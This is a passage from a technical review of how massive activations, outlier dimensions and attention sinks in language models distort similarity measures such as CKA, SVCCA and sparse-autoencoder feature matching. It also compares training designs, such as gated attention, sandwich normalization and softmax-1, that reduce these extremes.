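| Content of the two tables | Spikes of 2,000 | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | None | 0.09 |
| Unrelated | Same token in both | 0.99 |
| Unrelated | Different tokens | 0.001 |
| Unrelated | Only in one | 0.01 |
| Identical | None | 1.00 |
| Identical | Only in one | 0.09 |

The two tables in the last row differ in one value out of ten million, yet they score the same as unrelated noise. A spike can therefore create a similarity or hide one. Because CKA ignores rotation, its score depends on whether the spikes fall on the same tokens, not on which channels they occupy. Two Llama models that both have a spike only at the first token would probably score high regardless of what else they had in common. A model that also has spikes at periods, as Llama 2 7B does, could score low against a model that doesn't.

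An outlier dimension that stays at 8 for every token has no effect on CKA, because subtracting the mean removes it. An outlier dimension with a large variance does affect CKA, because each direction counts in proportion to the square of its variance. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* reported that the largest channel held about 9% of the variance on average. If the other 91% were spread evenly over 4,095 uncorrelated channels, that one channel would account for 98% of $\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F^2$. Real variance is less even, so the true share is smaller, but a channel with a modest share of the variance can still have a large influence on the score.

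### Which tokens carry the variance?

Dropping the first token seems like the obvious remedy. Using texts of at most 128 tokens, Delisle and Tan measured the share of a middle layer's variance that lies along its leading direction, with and without the first token. Llama and Gemma normally add a start marker to every text, so the table also shows runs without it.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
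|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.59% | 2.85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no start marker | 98.24% | 91.25% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.41% | 88.16% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.65% | 91.60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.87% | 99.68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.52% | 66.73% |
| Gemma 2 2B, no start marker | 8.79% | 8.69% |

Dropping the first position works for GPT-2 and for Llama with its usual start marker. It does little for Pythia and Qwen, where later tokens must also have extreme values. In the two Llama rows, both with the first position dropped, one direction holds 3% of the variance with the start marker and 91% without it. Apparently the marker keeps the spike at the first position, and without it some later tokens develop spikes as well.

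In Gemma, dropping the first position hardly reduced the share, but dropping special tokens as well reduced it to 14.87%. Padding may have pushed the start marker out of the first position in the shorter texts.

These figures cast doubt on a comparison between model families in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which counted the principal components needed to cover 50% to 95% of each layer's variance in 25 models. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the number drops sharply in the middle layers, where a few components cover even 95%. In Llama and Gemma, it declines gradually. The largest activation values fit this pattern, reaching about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

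The Llama values are probably low because Li and Subramani fed the models complete sentences but recorded states only at the words they wanted to classify. A start marker is never such a word, so their sample would miss Llama's main spike, as the 2.85% in the table does. GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia don't normally add a start marker, so the spike falls on the first word of the sentence, which can be one of the recorded words.

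Li and Subramani don't discuss this possibility, and nobody seems to have tested it on their data. Recording the start marker's state in Llama 3 8B would show whether it is correct. If the largest value jumps and the number of components collapses there, the gradual decline in Llama came from the choice of tokens. The finding of a collapse in Qwen would still stand, because that collapse persists without the first position.

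### When SVCCA keeps a single direction

SVCCA weights all the directions it keeps equally, regardless of their variance. A spike therefore can't dominate SVCCA the way it dominates CKA, but it can determine which directions SVCCA keeps.

The method first splits the centered table $X$ into perpendicular directions by singular value decomposition, $X = U S V^\top$. The diagonal of $S$ holds the sizes $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ of these directions. SVCCA keeps the smallest number $k$ that covers a chosen share of the variance, often 99%:

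$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i^2} \ge 0.99.$$

It treats $Y$ the same way and keeps $m$ directions. It then looks for combinations of the kept directions in $X$ that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in $Y$. If $U_k$ and $U'_m$ are the kept columns of the two $U$ matrices, these correlations $\rho_i$ are the singular values of $U_k^\top U'_m$, and the score is their average:

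$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{\min(k,m)} \sum_{i=1}^{\min(k,m)} \rho_i .$$

In Qwen2.5 7B, the leading direction accounts for 99.87% of the variance. A 99% cutoff would therefore keep that direction and discard the other 3,583, and dropping the first token wouldn't change this. Even if the cutoff keeps several hundred directions in the second model, the average contains only one correlation, because $\min(k,m)$ is 1. That correlation measures how well the second model's states can predict which tokens have a spike in Qwen. Most models can probably identify a first token, so the score could be close to 1 for two models that have nothing else in common.

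The damage is milder in GPT-2. Its leading direction holds 96.66% of the variance, so to reach a 99% cutoff, SVCCA has to cover another 2.34 of the remaining 3.34 percentage points. This amounts to a 70% cutoff for everything outside the leading direction. Two models with different spikes would have different effective cutoffs, and that difference alone could raise or lower their similarity score. A researcher can avoid this by removing the spikes before applying the cutoff, or by keeping the same number of directions in both models.

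### Two dictionaries of one model

Spikes can also make two descriptions of the same model differ. Delisle and Tan studied sparse autoencoders, whose learned features are directions in the residual stream. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of thousands of features and could rebuild a state by adding together at most 64 of them. Researchers hope the features correspond to concepts the model uses. If so, two autoencoders trained on the same states from different random starting weights should learn similar dictionaries.

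Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if some feature in the other dictionary had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. They ranked features by how much deleting each one from the rebuilt state raised the model's loss. In one experiment on Pythia-160M, only 4% of the 50 most important features were shared. When they removed the leading direction from the states before training, the figure rose to 86%. Removing up to 49 more directions gave figures between 74% and 90%, so the leading direction accounted for nearly all of the mismatch.

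The reason is that an autoencoder can rebuild a single strong direction in endlessly many ways. Call that direction $v$, and let $u$ be any direction perpendicular to it. The two features

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

add up to $2\cos\theta\, v$, because the $u$ parts cancel. One training run may settle on $u$ and another on some other perpendicular direction $u'$. With $\theta = 60°$, a feature from the first run has a cosine of only 0.25 with one from the second, although both pairs rebuild $v$ exactly. Deleting one feature of a pair leaves its $u$ part uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes the feature look important.

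The rise from 4% to 86% covers only the 50 most important features. Across the whole dictionary, the shared proportion in the main Pythia-160M experiment fell only slightly, from 49.0% to 46.5%. Both dictionaries came from the same model weights, so the 4% figure isn't evidence that anything in Pythia differed. A researcher who compares two models through their most important features could therefore find a large mismatch that the models didn't cause.

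Extreme values also distort comparisons made with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two sets of states so that researchers can see which features the two sets share. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on several pairs of states from Pythia-1.4B, including pairs from two layers and from two stages of training. Crosscoders trained from different random starts shared about 3% of their top 50 features, and removing the leading direction from each set of states raised this to between 83% and 93%. Rescaling each set as a whole didn't help, because the extreme values stayed just as large relative to the rest of the set.

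### Dropping tokens

Every repair discards something, and when comparing models, what is lost matters as much as what is gained. Dropping the affected tokens discards the least information about ordinary text. In Pythia and Qwen, position is unreliable for identifying these tokens, and the length of a token's state vector works better. Delisle and Tan dropped every state more than five times as long as the median in Qwen3-8B. This removed 0.8% of the states, and the leading direction's share in layer 7 fell from 99.71% to 2.91%. Cutoffs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result in that layer. But in layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing and left the share at 75%, so one cutoff won't suit all layers.

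The researcher must recalculate the channel means after dropping the tokens with extreme values. If one token in 80 has a spike of 2,000 in a channel, it raises that channel's mean by 25. Subtracting the old mean would leave every ordinary token at about −25 in that channel, which is enough to dominate cosine similarity again.

Dropping the tokens that have spikes discards information about where the spikes occur. If one model has spikes at period tokens and the other doesn't, that is a real difference that affects whether one model could run on the other's states. The researcher can report it separately by comparing the lists of dropped tokens. Dropping tokens also leaves outlier dimensions in place.

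### Standardizing or dropping channels

Standardizing each channel handles both outlier dimensions and spikes. In the random example with a shared spike, it reduces the CKA from 0.99 to 0.09, the correct value for unrelated tables. But it also removes the differences in size between channels, which Kornblith and colleagues considered informative. A channel that barely varies and holds mostly noise then counts as much as any other. If the sample includes spike tokens, standardization also makes the ordinary values in the spike channels very small. With one spike of 2,000 per 80 tokens, the standard deviation is about 220, so ordinary values of size 1 shrink to about 0.005.

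Standardization also depends on each extreme lying along a single channel. If both tables are rotated so that each spike is spread evenly over all 1,000 channels, every channel within a table has nearly the same standard deviation. Dividing by it then barely changes the CKA, which stays near 0.99, whereas standardizing the original tables lowered it to 0.09. Rotating two models without changing their predictions could therefore change their CKA after standardization.

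Dropping the most variable channels has the same limitation. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu et al., 2026) uses this method to study how GPT-2 responds to typing errors, replaced words and shuffled text. It drops the five channels with the highest variance on clean text, then compares the states for clean and damaged text using linear CKA. The states for misspelled text were the least similar to those for the original, while those for shuffled text were relatively similar. If the five channels had been kept, a spike at the first token, which hardly depends on the text, would probably have pushed all the scores toward 1.

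Dropping five channels was sensible within one model, where the same channels exist on both sides of the comparison. Between models, a researcher would have to choose the channels separately for each, and five may be too many for one model and too few for another. In several models, outlier dimensions also favor the prediction of common words, so dropping them may remove a real similarity between two models.

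### Removing leading directions

Removing leading directions works just as well on a rotated model. It also seems to remove little of the information about meaning. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on the states of eight models for four tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Average accuracy ranged from about 79% to 87%, and removing the leading direction never changed it by more than 0.2 percentage points. More of the information about position was lost. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of variation in token position that a linear fit could predict fell from 97% to 68%.

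It is hard to know how many directions to remove. Timkey and van Schijndel also tried removing the seven leading directions, after which the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa agreed poorly with human ratings. In RoBERTa, removing only one worked better. A layer without a spike still has a leading direction, which may hold ordinary content. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, that direction accounts for only 11% of the variance, and removing it lowered the sharing of important features from 96% to 92%. Removing one direction from each of two models could therefore delete a spike from one and real content from the other. Before removing a direction, a researcher should check whether it disappears when the longest states are dropped.

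### Comparing nearest neighbors

Another kind of score largely avoids the effect of large values by comparing only which tokens are close together. For each token, the researcher finds the ten nearest tokens in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. A spike token is too far away to appear on an ordinary token's list, so it affects little besides its own list. For the two tables that differ in one value out of ten million, more than 99.9% of neighbors would match, even though their CKA is 0.09. For unrelated tables of 10,000 tokens, about 0.1% would match by chance, whether or not the tables share a spike.

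An outlier dimension with a large variance can still determine which tokens are close, so this score may need standardization too. The score also doesn't measure the overall arrangement of tokens. Two models could both place each word next to its synonyms but arrange these groups completely differently, and the score would be nearly perfect. An affine map has to reproduce the overall arrangement, so a high score is poor evidence that a stitch would work.

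### A control for shared spikes

A control can reveal whether spikes are producing a high CKA. It keeps the spike tokens of the two models paired but pairs each ordinary token in one model with a random ordinary token in the other. This destroys any agreement about the text and preserves the spikes. In the random example, the score would stay at 0.99. If the score for two real models also stays high, it reflects the spikes, but if it falls to the level expected for unrelated tables, the agreement came from the ordinary tokens.

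## Can a language model be trained without these extremes?

Masks, cutoffs and controls deal with extremes that training has already produced. Researchers could instead compare models that never developed these extremes. Engineers want such models too, because a few huge values reduce the accuracy of the low-precision arithmetic that lets large models run with less memory and compute.

Sun and colleagues, who located the step-up and step-down blocks in pretrained models, also trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one setting at a time. They report a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings of 5,000 steps with 2 million tokens each give only 10 billion. For each model they report perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio, which is the share of attention heads in which one token from the first half of a 64-token text receives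 more than 30% of the attention on average.

### Changing the normalization

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (the usual design) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three alternatives shrank the spikes, kept the sinks and predicted text at least as well as the usual design. The differences in perplexity are small, and Sun and colleagues give only one result per setting.

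Sandwich normalization applies a second RMSNorm to each block's output before it is added to the residual stream. In a stream with 4,096 channels, a normalized output has a length of 64, so a block can't add more than 64 to any channel unless the learned gains are large. Without large gains, a value of 520 would need contributions from at least nine blocks, rather than from a single step-up block.

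The query-key variant keeps the normalization at the end of the block but drops the usual one at the start, and normalizes only the queries and keys inside attention. Spikes nearly disappear in this variant, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the main purpose of spikes is to influence queries and keys. This doesn't quite follow, because a spike could still produce a nearly constant key. Normalizing a key changes its length but not its direction. However, the values and the feed-forward blocks now seem to take the raw stream as input, so a spike in the thousands would reach them at full size. That could explain why training suppresses spikes, whatever their purpose.

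DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that acts on each channel separately,

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Since $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, a value of 2,000 comes out no larger than $\gamma + \beta$ (for positive $\gamma$), and the other channels don't shrink as they would under RMSNorm. A spike therefore can't turn a token into a nearly constant vector in a DynamicTanh model, and training has little reason to create one.

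The sinks survive all three changes because attention weights still have to sum to one, so heads still need a harmless place for unwanted attention. The first token remains convenient because it can attend only to itself, which makes it easy to distinguish even without a spike. Sun and colleagues found that the DynamicTanh model still used the first token as its sink, though they don't identify how.

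### Does DynamicTanh make the model worse?

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result with DynamicTanh in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. In a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens, DynamicTanh cut the largest activation from about 6,000 to 73 but raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216, an increase of about 29% in perplexity.

The learning rate probably explains most of the disagreement. The standard model in this comparison used a rate of 0.0043, but the DynamicTanh model diverged at every rate above 0.0005. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003, below that limit, for all their normalization tests. Their standard model gained almost nothing from higher rates, so the low rate did not put DynamicTanh at a disadvantage. Removing normalization seems to be harmless only when the best learning rate is already low.

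### The feed-forward block and weight decay

In pretrained Llama models, a feed-forward block produces the spike by multiplying two projections of the same input, a design called SwiGLU. Sun and colleagues tested whether spikes depend on this design.

| Feed-forward design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GeLU, without the multiplication | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
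| One linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention layers instead | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

All four designs developed large values. SwiGLU and GeLU blocks can produce a spike in one step, while the other two designs build it up over several layers. The multiplication in SwiGLU therefore explains how spikes form in Llama models, but not why.

Spike size also depends on weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero during training. Without it, the largest activation rose to 12,275, the sink ratio fell to 33.8%, and perplexity rose to 10.4. A larger spike helps the model little because the spike already dominates the normalized vector. Training on twice as many tokens lowered the largest activation to 1,848 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3%.

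The largest spikes came from models that were not trained to predict the early tokens of a text. One of them, trained to predict only tokens at positions 1,024 to 4,096, had a largest activation of 38,470 but a sink ratio of 13.0%, with the same perplexity as the standard model. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help attention heads ignore distant text when the prediction depends on nearby words. However, they measured sinks on 64-token texts, and this model was never trained to predict tokens that early, so its attention on long texts may look different.

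### Letting attention heads close

If a head uses a sink to avoid adding anything to the stream, a direct way to switch off its output should make the sink unnecessary. Gated attention provides one. It multiplies the head's output $Y$ by a gate computed from the current token's normalized state $X$:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW),$$

where $W$ is learned, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1.

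*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several gates in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token. The table shows the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.03 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| One per output channel | 5.76 | 4.8% | 94 |
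| One per head | 5.79 | 7.3% | 98 |
| One per channel of the values | 5.82 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 5.92 | 36.4% | 471 |
| One per output channel, never below one half | 5.90 | 45.1% | 892 |

A gate on the output removes most of the spikes and most of the sink if it depends on the input and can close almost completely. Gating the values, the vectors that attention averages, cut the spikes nearly as much but left well over half of the sink. Like the normalization tests, this result shows that sinks can exist without large spikes.

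Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7B models. A per-channel gate that depended on the current state lowered the sink ratio to 4.5% and the largest activation to 202, with a perplexity of 10.0. Gates that were fixed, or that depended only on a token's position or starting vector, left the largest activation between about 1,750 and 1,970.

Gates don't always remove the extremes, though. In the 2-billion-parameter models of Qiu, Huang and colleagues, gated attention only lowered the largest activation from about 6,000 to 2,800. They attribute the remaining extremes mainly to outlier dimensions, which they call residual sinks.

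They argue that a model uses these dimensions to control the size of all the others through RMSNorm. A large value in one channel shrinks the other channels during normalization, and if the learned gain on the large channel is close to zero, that channel almost vanishes too. In models that rely on this effect, they found gains as low as 0.006 in the outlier dimensions, compared with an average of about 1.

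To test the idea, they added a small gate after each RMSNorm, which lets the model shrink its inputs directly. In a model that already had gated attention, this lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. Capping the residual stream worked much less well. Training diverged with a cap of 100 in a model without gates, although with gated attention even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. These results are good evidence that models use the extreme values but can achieve the same effect in other ways.

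One of their fixes may not help someone who wants to stitch models. It multiplies each channel by a learned number just before normalization, so a modest value in the stream becomes large only inside the block. This reduced the largest activation in the stream to 640. But the multiplier would also enlarge any error that a stitch makes in that channel, so a stream without extreme activations can still be sensitive to errors in a few channels.

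### Changing the softmax and the optimizer

*From Attention to Activation* attributes sinks to the softmax, the function that makes attention weights sum to one, and outlier dimensions to the Adam optimizer. It proposes a fix for each. The first is a modified softmax,

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}},$$

whose weights can sum to less than one. If all the scores $x_j$ are very negative, the head reads almost nothing. The second is OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. No channel then has a special status in the optimizer.

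The paper reports tests of all four combinations in GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. In the table, "first token on top" is the share of cases in which a token attends most to the first token. Kurtosis is about 3 when no channel stands out.

| Softmax | Optimizer | Perplexity | First token on top | Largest value at first token | Kurtosis at later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adam | 22.9 | 52.7% | 7,018 | 141.5 |
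| Softmax-1 | Adam | 22.7 | 2.4% | 1,134 | 144.2 |
| Standard | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 42.4% | 4,285 | 20.2 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 1.9% | 318 | 7.3 |

Softmax-1 removed the sink and most of the spike but did not reduce the high kurtosis in later tokens, which outlier dimensions cause. OrthoAdam had roughly the opposite effect. This supports the paper's claim that the two problems are unrelated.

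Its Llama-style model of the same size doesn't fit that claim. OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis at later tokens almost unchanged (169.5 compared with 170.0), and softmax-1 alone raised it slightly. The two together reduced it to 6.9. In that model, whatever produces the sink must also help maintain the outlier dimensions.

The normalization also matters. All these models used an RMSNorm with a single learned gain for the whole vector. In a shorter test with GPT-2-style models, kurtosis was 3.0 with both fixes but rose to 380.9 when each channel had its own gain, which is the usual design. Changing only the optimizer in a standard recipe therefore doesn't remove the extremes.

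A kurtosis near 3 could also hide an unusually long vector, because rotating a spike lowers its kurtosis without shortening the vector. That doesn't seem to have happened in the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters. With both fixes, its largest value averaged 182 at the first token and 132 at later tokens. Because kurtosis was near 3 at both positions, the first token's vector can be only about 1.4 times as long as the others. In the standard version, the largest value at the first token was 56,798. Perplexity barely changed, from 13.4 to 13.3.

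### A separate channel for the answer

The residual stream is both a workspace that blocks keep changing and the place that holds the answer the model finally reads out, and these two roles could conflict. Massive activations might be a makeshift way to keep something stable in this overloaded stream. Vemula (2026) tested this in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* by splitting the stream in two.

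Blocks can write to and erase from the scratch stream $D$. The output stream $C$ only accumulates:

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\, P(D_\ell),$$

where $P$ is a learned map and $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from $C$ alone. If overloading caused the extremes, $C$ should be free of them.

Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters. The table shows the size and concentration of the most prominent channel in the larger models. Size is relative to the median channel, and concentration is the channel's average size on the first token divided by its average size on all tokens.

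| Model and stream | Relative size | Concentration on first token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with query-key normalization | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Split, output stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Split, output stream, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Split, scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |

The output stream developed an extreme channel, which was most extreme at the first token. The sparsity penalty discourages the model from adding to the output stream. Making the penalty six times stronger raised the concentration and increased the share of layers in which the same channel was the most prominent from 58% to 96%. Vemula concludes that models rebuild massive activations wherever they read out the answer, which suggests that the activations have a function.

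The evidence for rebuilding is weak. Channel 22 is the most prominent in both streams, and the output stream may inherit this extreme from the scratch stream, since $C$ is a sum of mapped copies of $D$ and $P$ starts training as the identity. Also, although the sparsity penalty intensified the pattern, it made the channel slightly smaller relative to the median.

Another problem is that the most prominent channel in the baseline, the standard model, is no larger on the first token than elsewhere, so it behaves like an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation. The 290M models also predict text worse than the 160M ones, with a perplexity of about 56 compared with 41, which suggests they needed more training. Vemula acknowledges that the models are small and that each configuration was trained with only one random seed.

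Even taken at face value, the result is consistent with the normalization experiments. Splitting the stream removes the overloading, but every block and the final prediction step still read their input through RMSNorm. The split model can therefore still benefit from a spike in the scratch stream, which can shrink the rest of a token and give attention heads a constant key. Query-key normalization did reduce the extremes in Vemula's standard model, as expected if normalization is the cause. Adding sandwich normalization to the split model would test this explanation directly.

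Extremes can also have a function without being necessary. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that spikes protect training from oversized gradients. Many tokens attend to the first one, so the gradients flowing back through attention accumulate there. RMSNorm divides the gradient passing back through it by the size of its input vector, so a spike in that vector makes the gradient smaller. This would help explain why gates that remove sinks usually shrink spikes as well. But the sandwich models kept their sinks, lost most of their spikes and trained well, so spikes can't be the only way to control these gradients.

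### Which released models have fewer extremes?

Some of these designs are already in use. Qiu, Huang and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared four large open models. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 have attention sinks, massive activations and outlier dimensions. Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, has weaker sinks and no value above 38.5 in its residual stream, but channel 1572 is still an outlier on every token.

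OpenAI's GPT-OSS has learned sinks, which give each head somewhere other than a real token to put unwanted attention. According to Qiu, Huang and colleagues, the model's real tokens have neither sinks nor massive activations, although outlier dimensions remain. The survey of 24 open checkpoints described earlier seems to conflict with this, since it found a sudden jump and a long plateau in GPT-OSS's largest values. The two accounts may be compatible, because a plateau can be low and Qiu, Huang and colleagues averaged their plots over layers. Given this uncertainty, GPT-OSS's activations should be measured before the model is stitched.

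Extra normalization gives mixed results in released models. Sun and colleagues took their query-key variant from Olmo 3, an open model family. Google's Gemma 3 normalizes both the input and the output of each block, much like the sandwich design. Yet the same survey found a value close to 700,000 in one version of Gemma 3, probably because of the learned gains after the second normalization. Sandwich normalization makes spikes harder to write but doesn't cap their size.

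*μnit Scaling* (2025), which presents a recipe for training with 8-bit numbers, found no outliers in the inputs to attention and feed-forward blocks in its models with 1, 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, while standard models had outliers at all four sizes. The paper doesn't identify the cause of the difference.

### Would models without extremes be easier to compare?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether models trained without extremes are easier to stitch together or score as more alike. Comparing released models can't answer this, because Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS also differ from older models in data, size and much else. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) connects several existing models through a shared interface, but comparisons among those models have the same limitation.

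A proper test needs at least two models of each design, trained on the same data from different random seeds and stopped at the same loss. One would stitch the two models of each design together at the same depth, compute their linear CKA on the same text, and check whether the pair without extremes does better. Zhang and Xin's experiment is a useful template, although it would need a receiver good at the task.

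Starting with the models from *From Attention to Activation* would take little compute. Two seeds for each of the four combinations would require only eight models with 130 million parameters, and would separate the effect of spikes from that of outlier dimensions. DynamicTanh would be a poor choice because the two designs would differ in more than their extremes. It acts on each channel separately, so rotating the stream generally changes the model's predictions.

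Without these extremes, an exact affine stitch would probably improve only a little, since a group of similar spikes takes up only about one direction in the least-squares fit. Rotations, low-rank maps and maps trained by gradient descent should benefit more. Linear CKA could well fall, because the two models would no longer share a first-token spike that raises the score.

A second test of the pair with extremes should leave the spike tokens out of the fit and put the receiver's own constants back in their place. If the pair then does as well as the one trained without extremes, handling the spikes after training is enough. If it still does worse, the extremes probably affect how models represent ordinary tokens, and no correction to the measurement would remove that difference.
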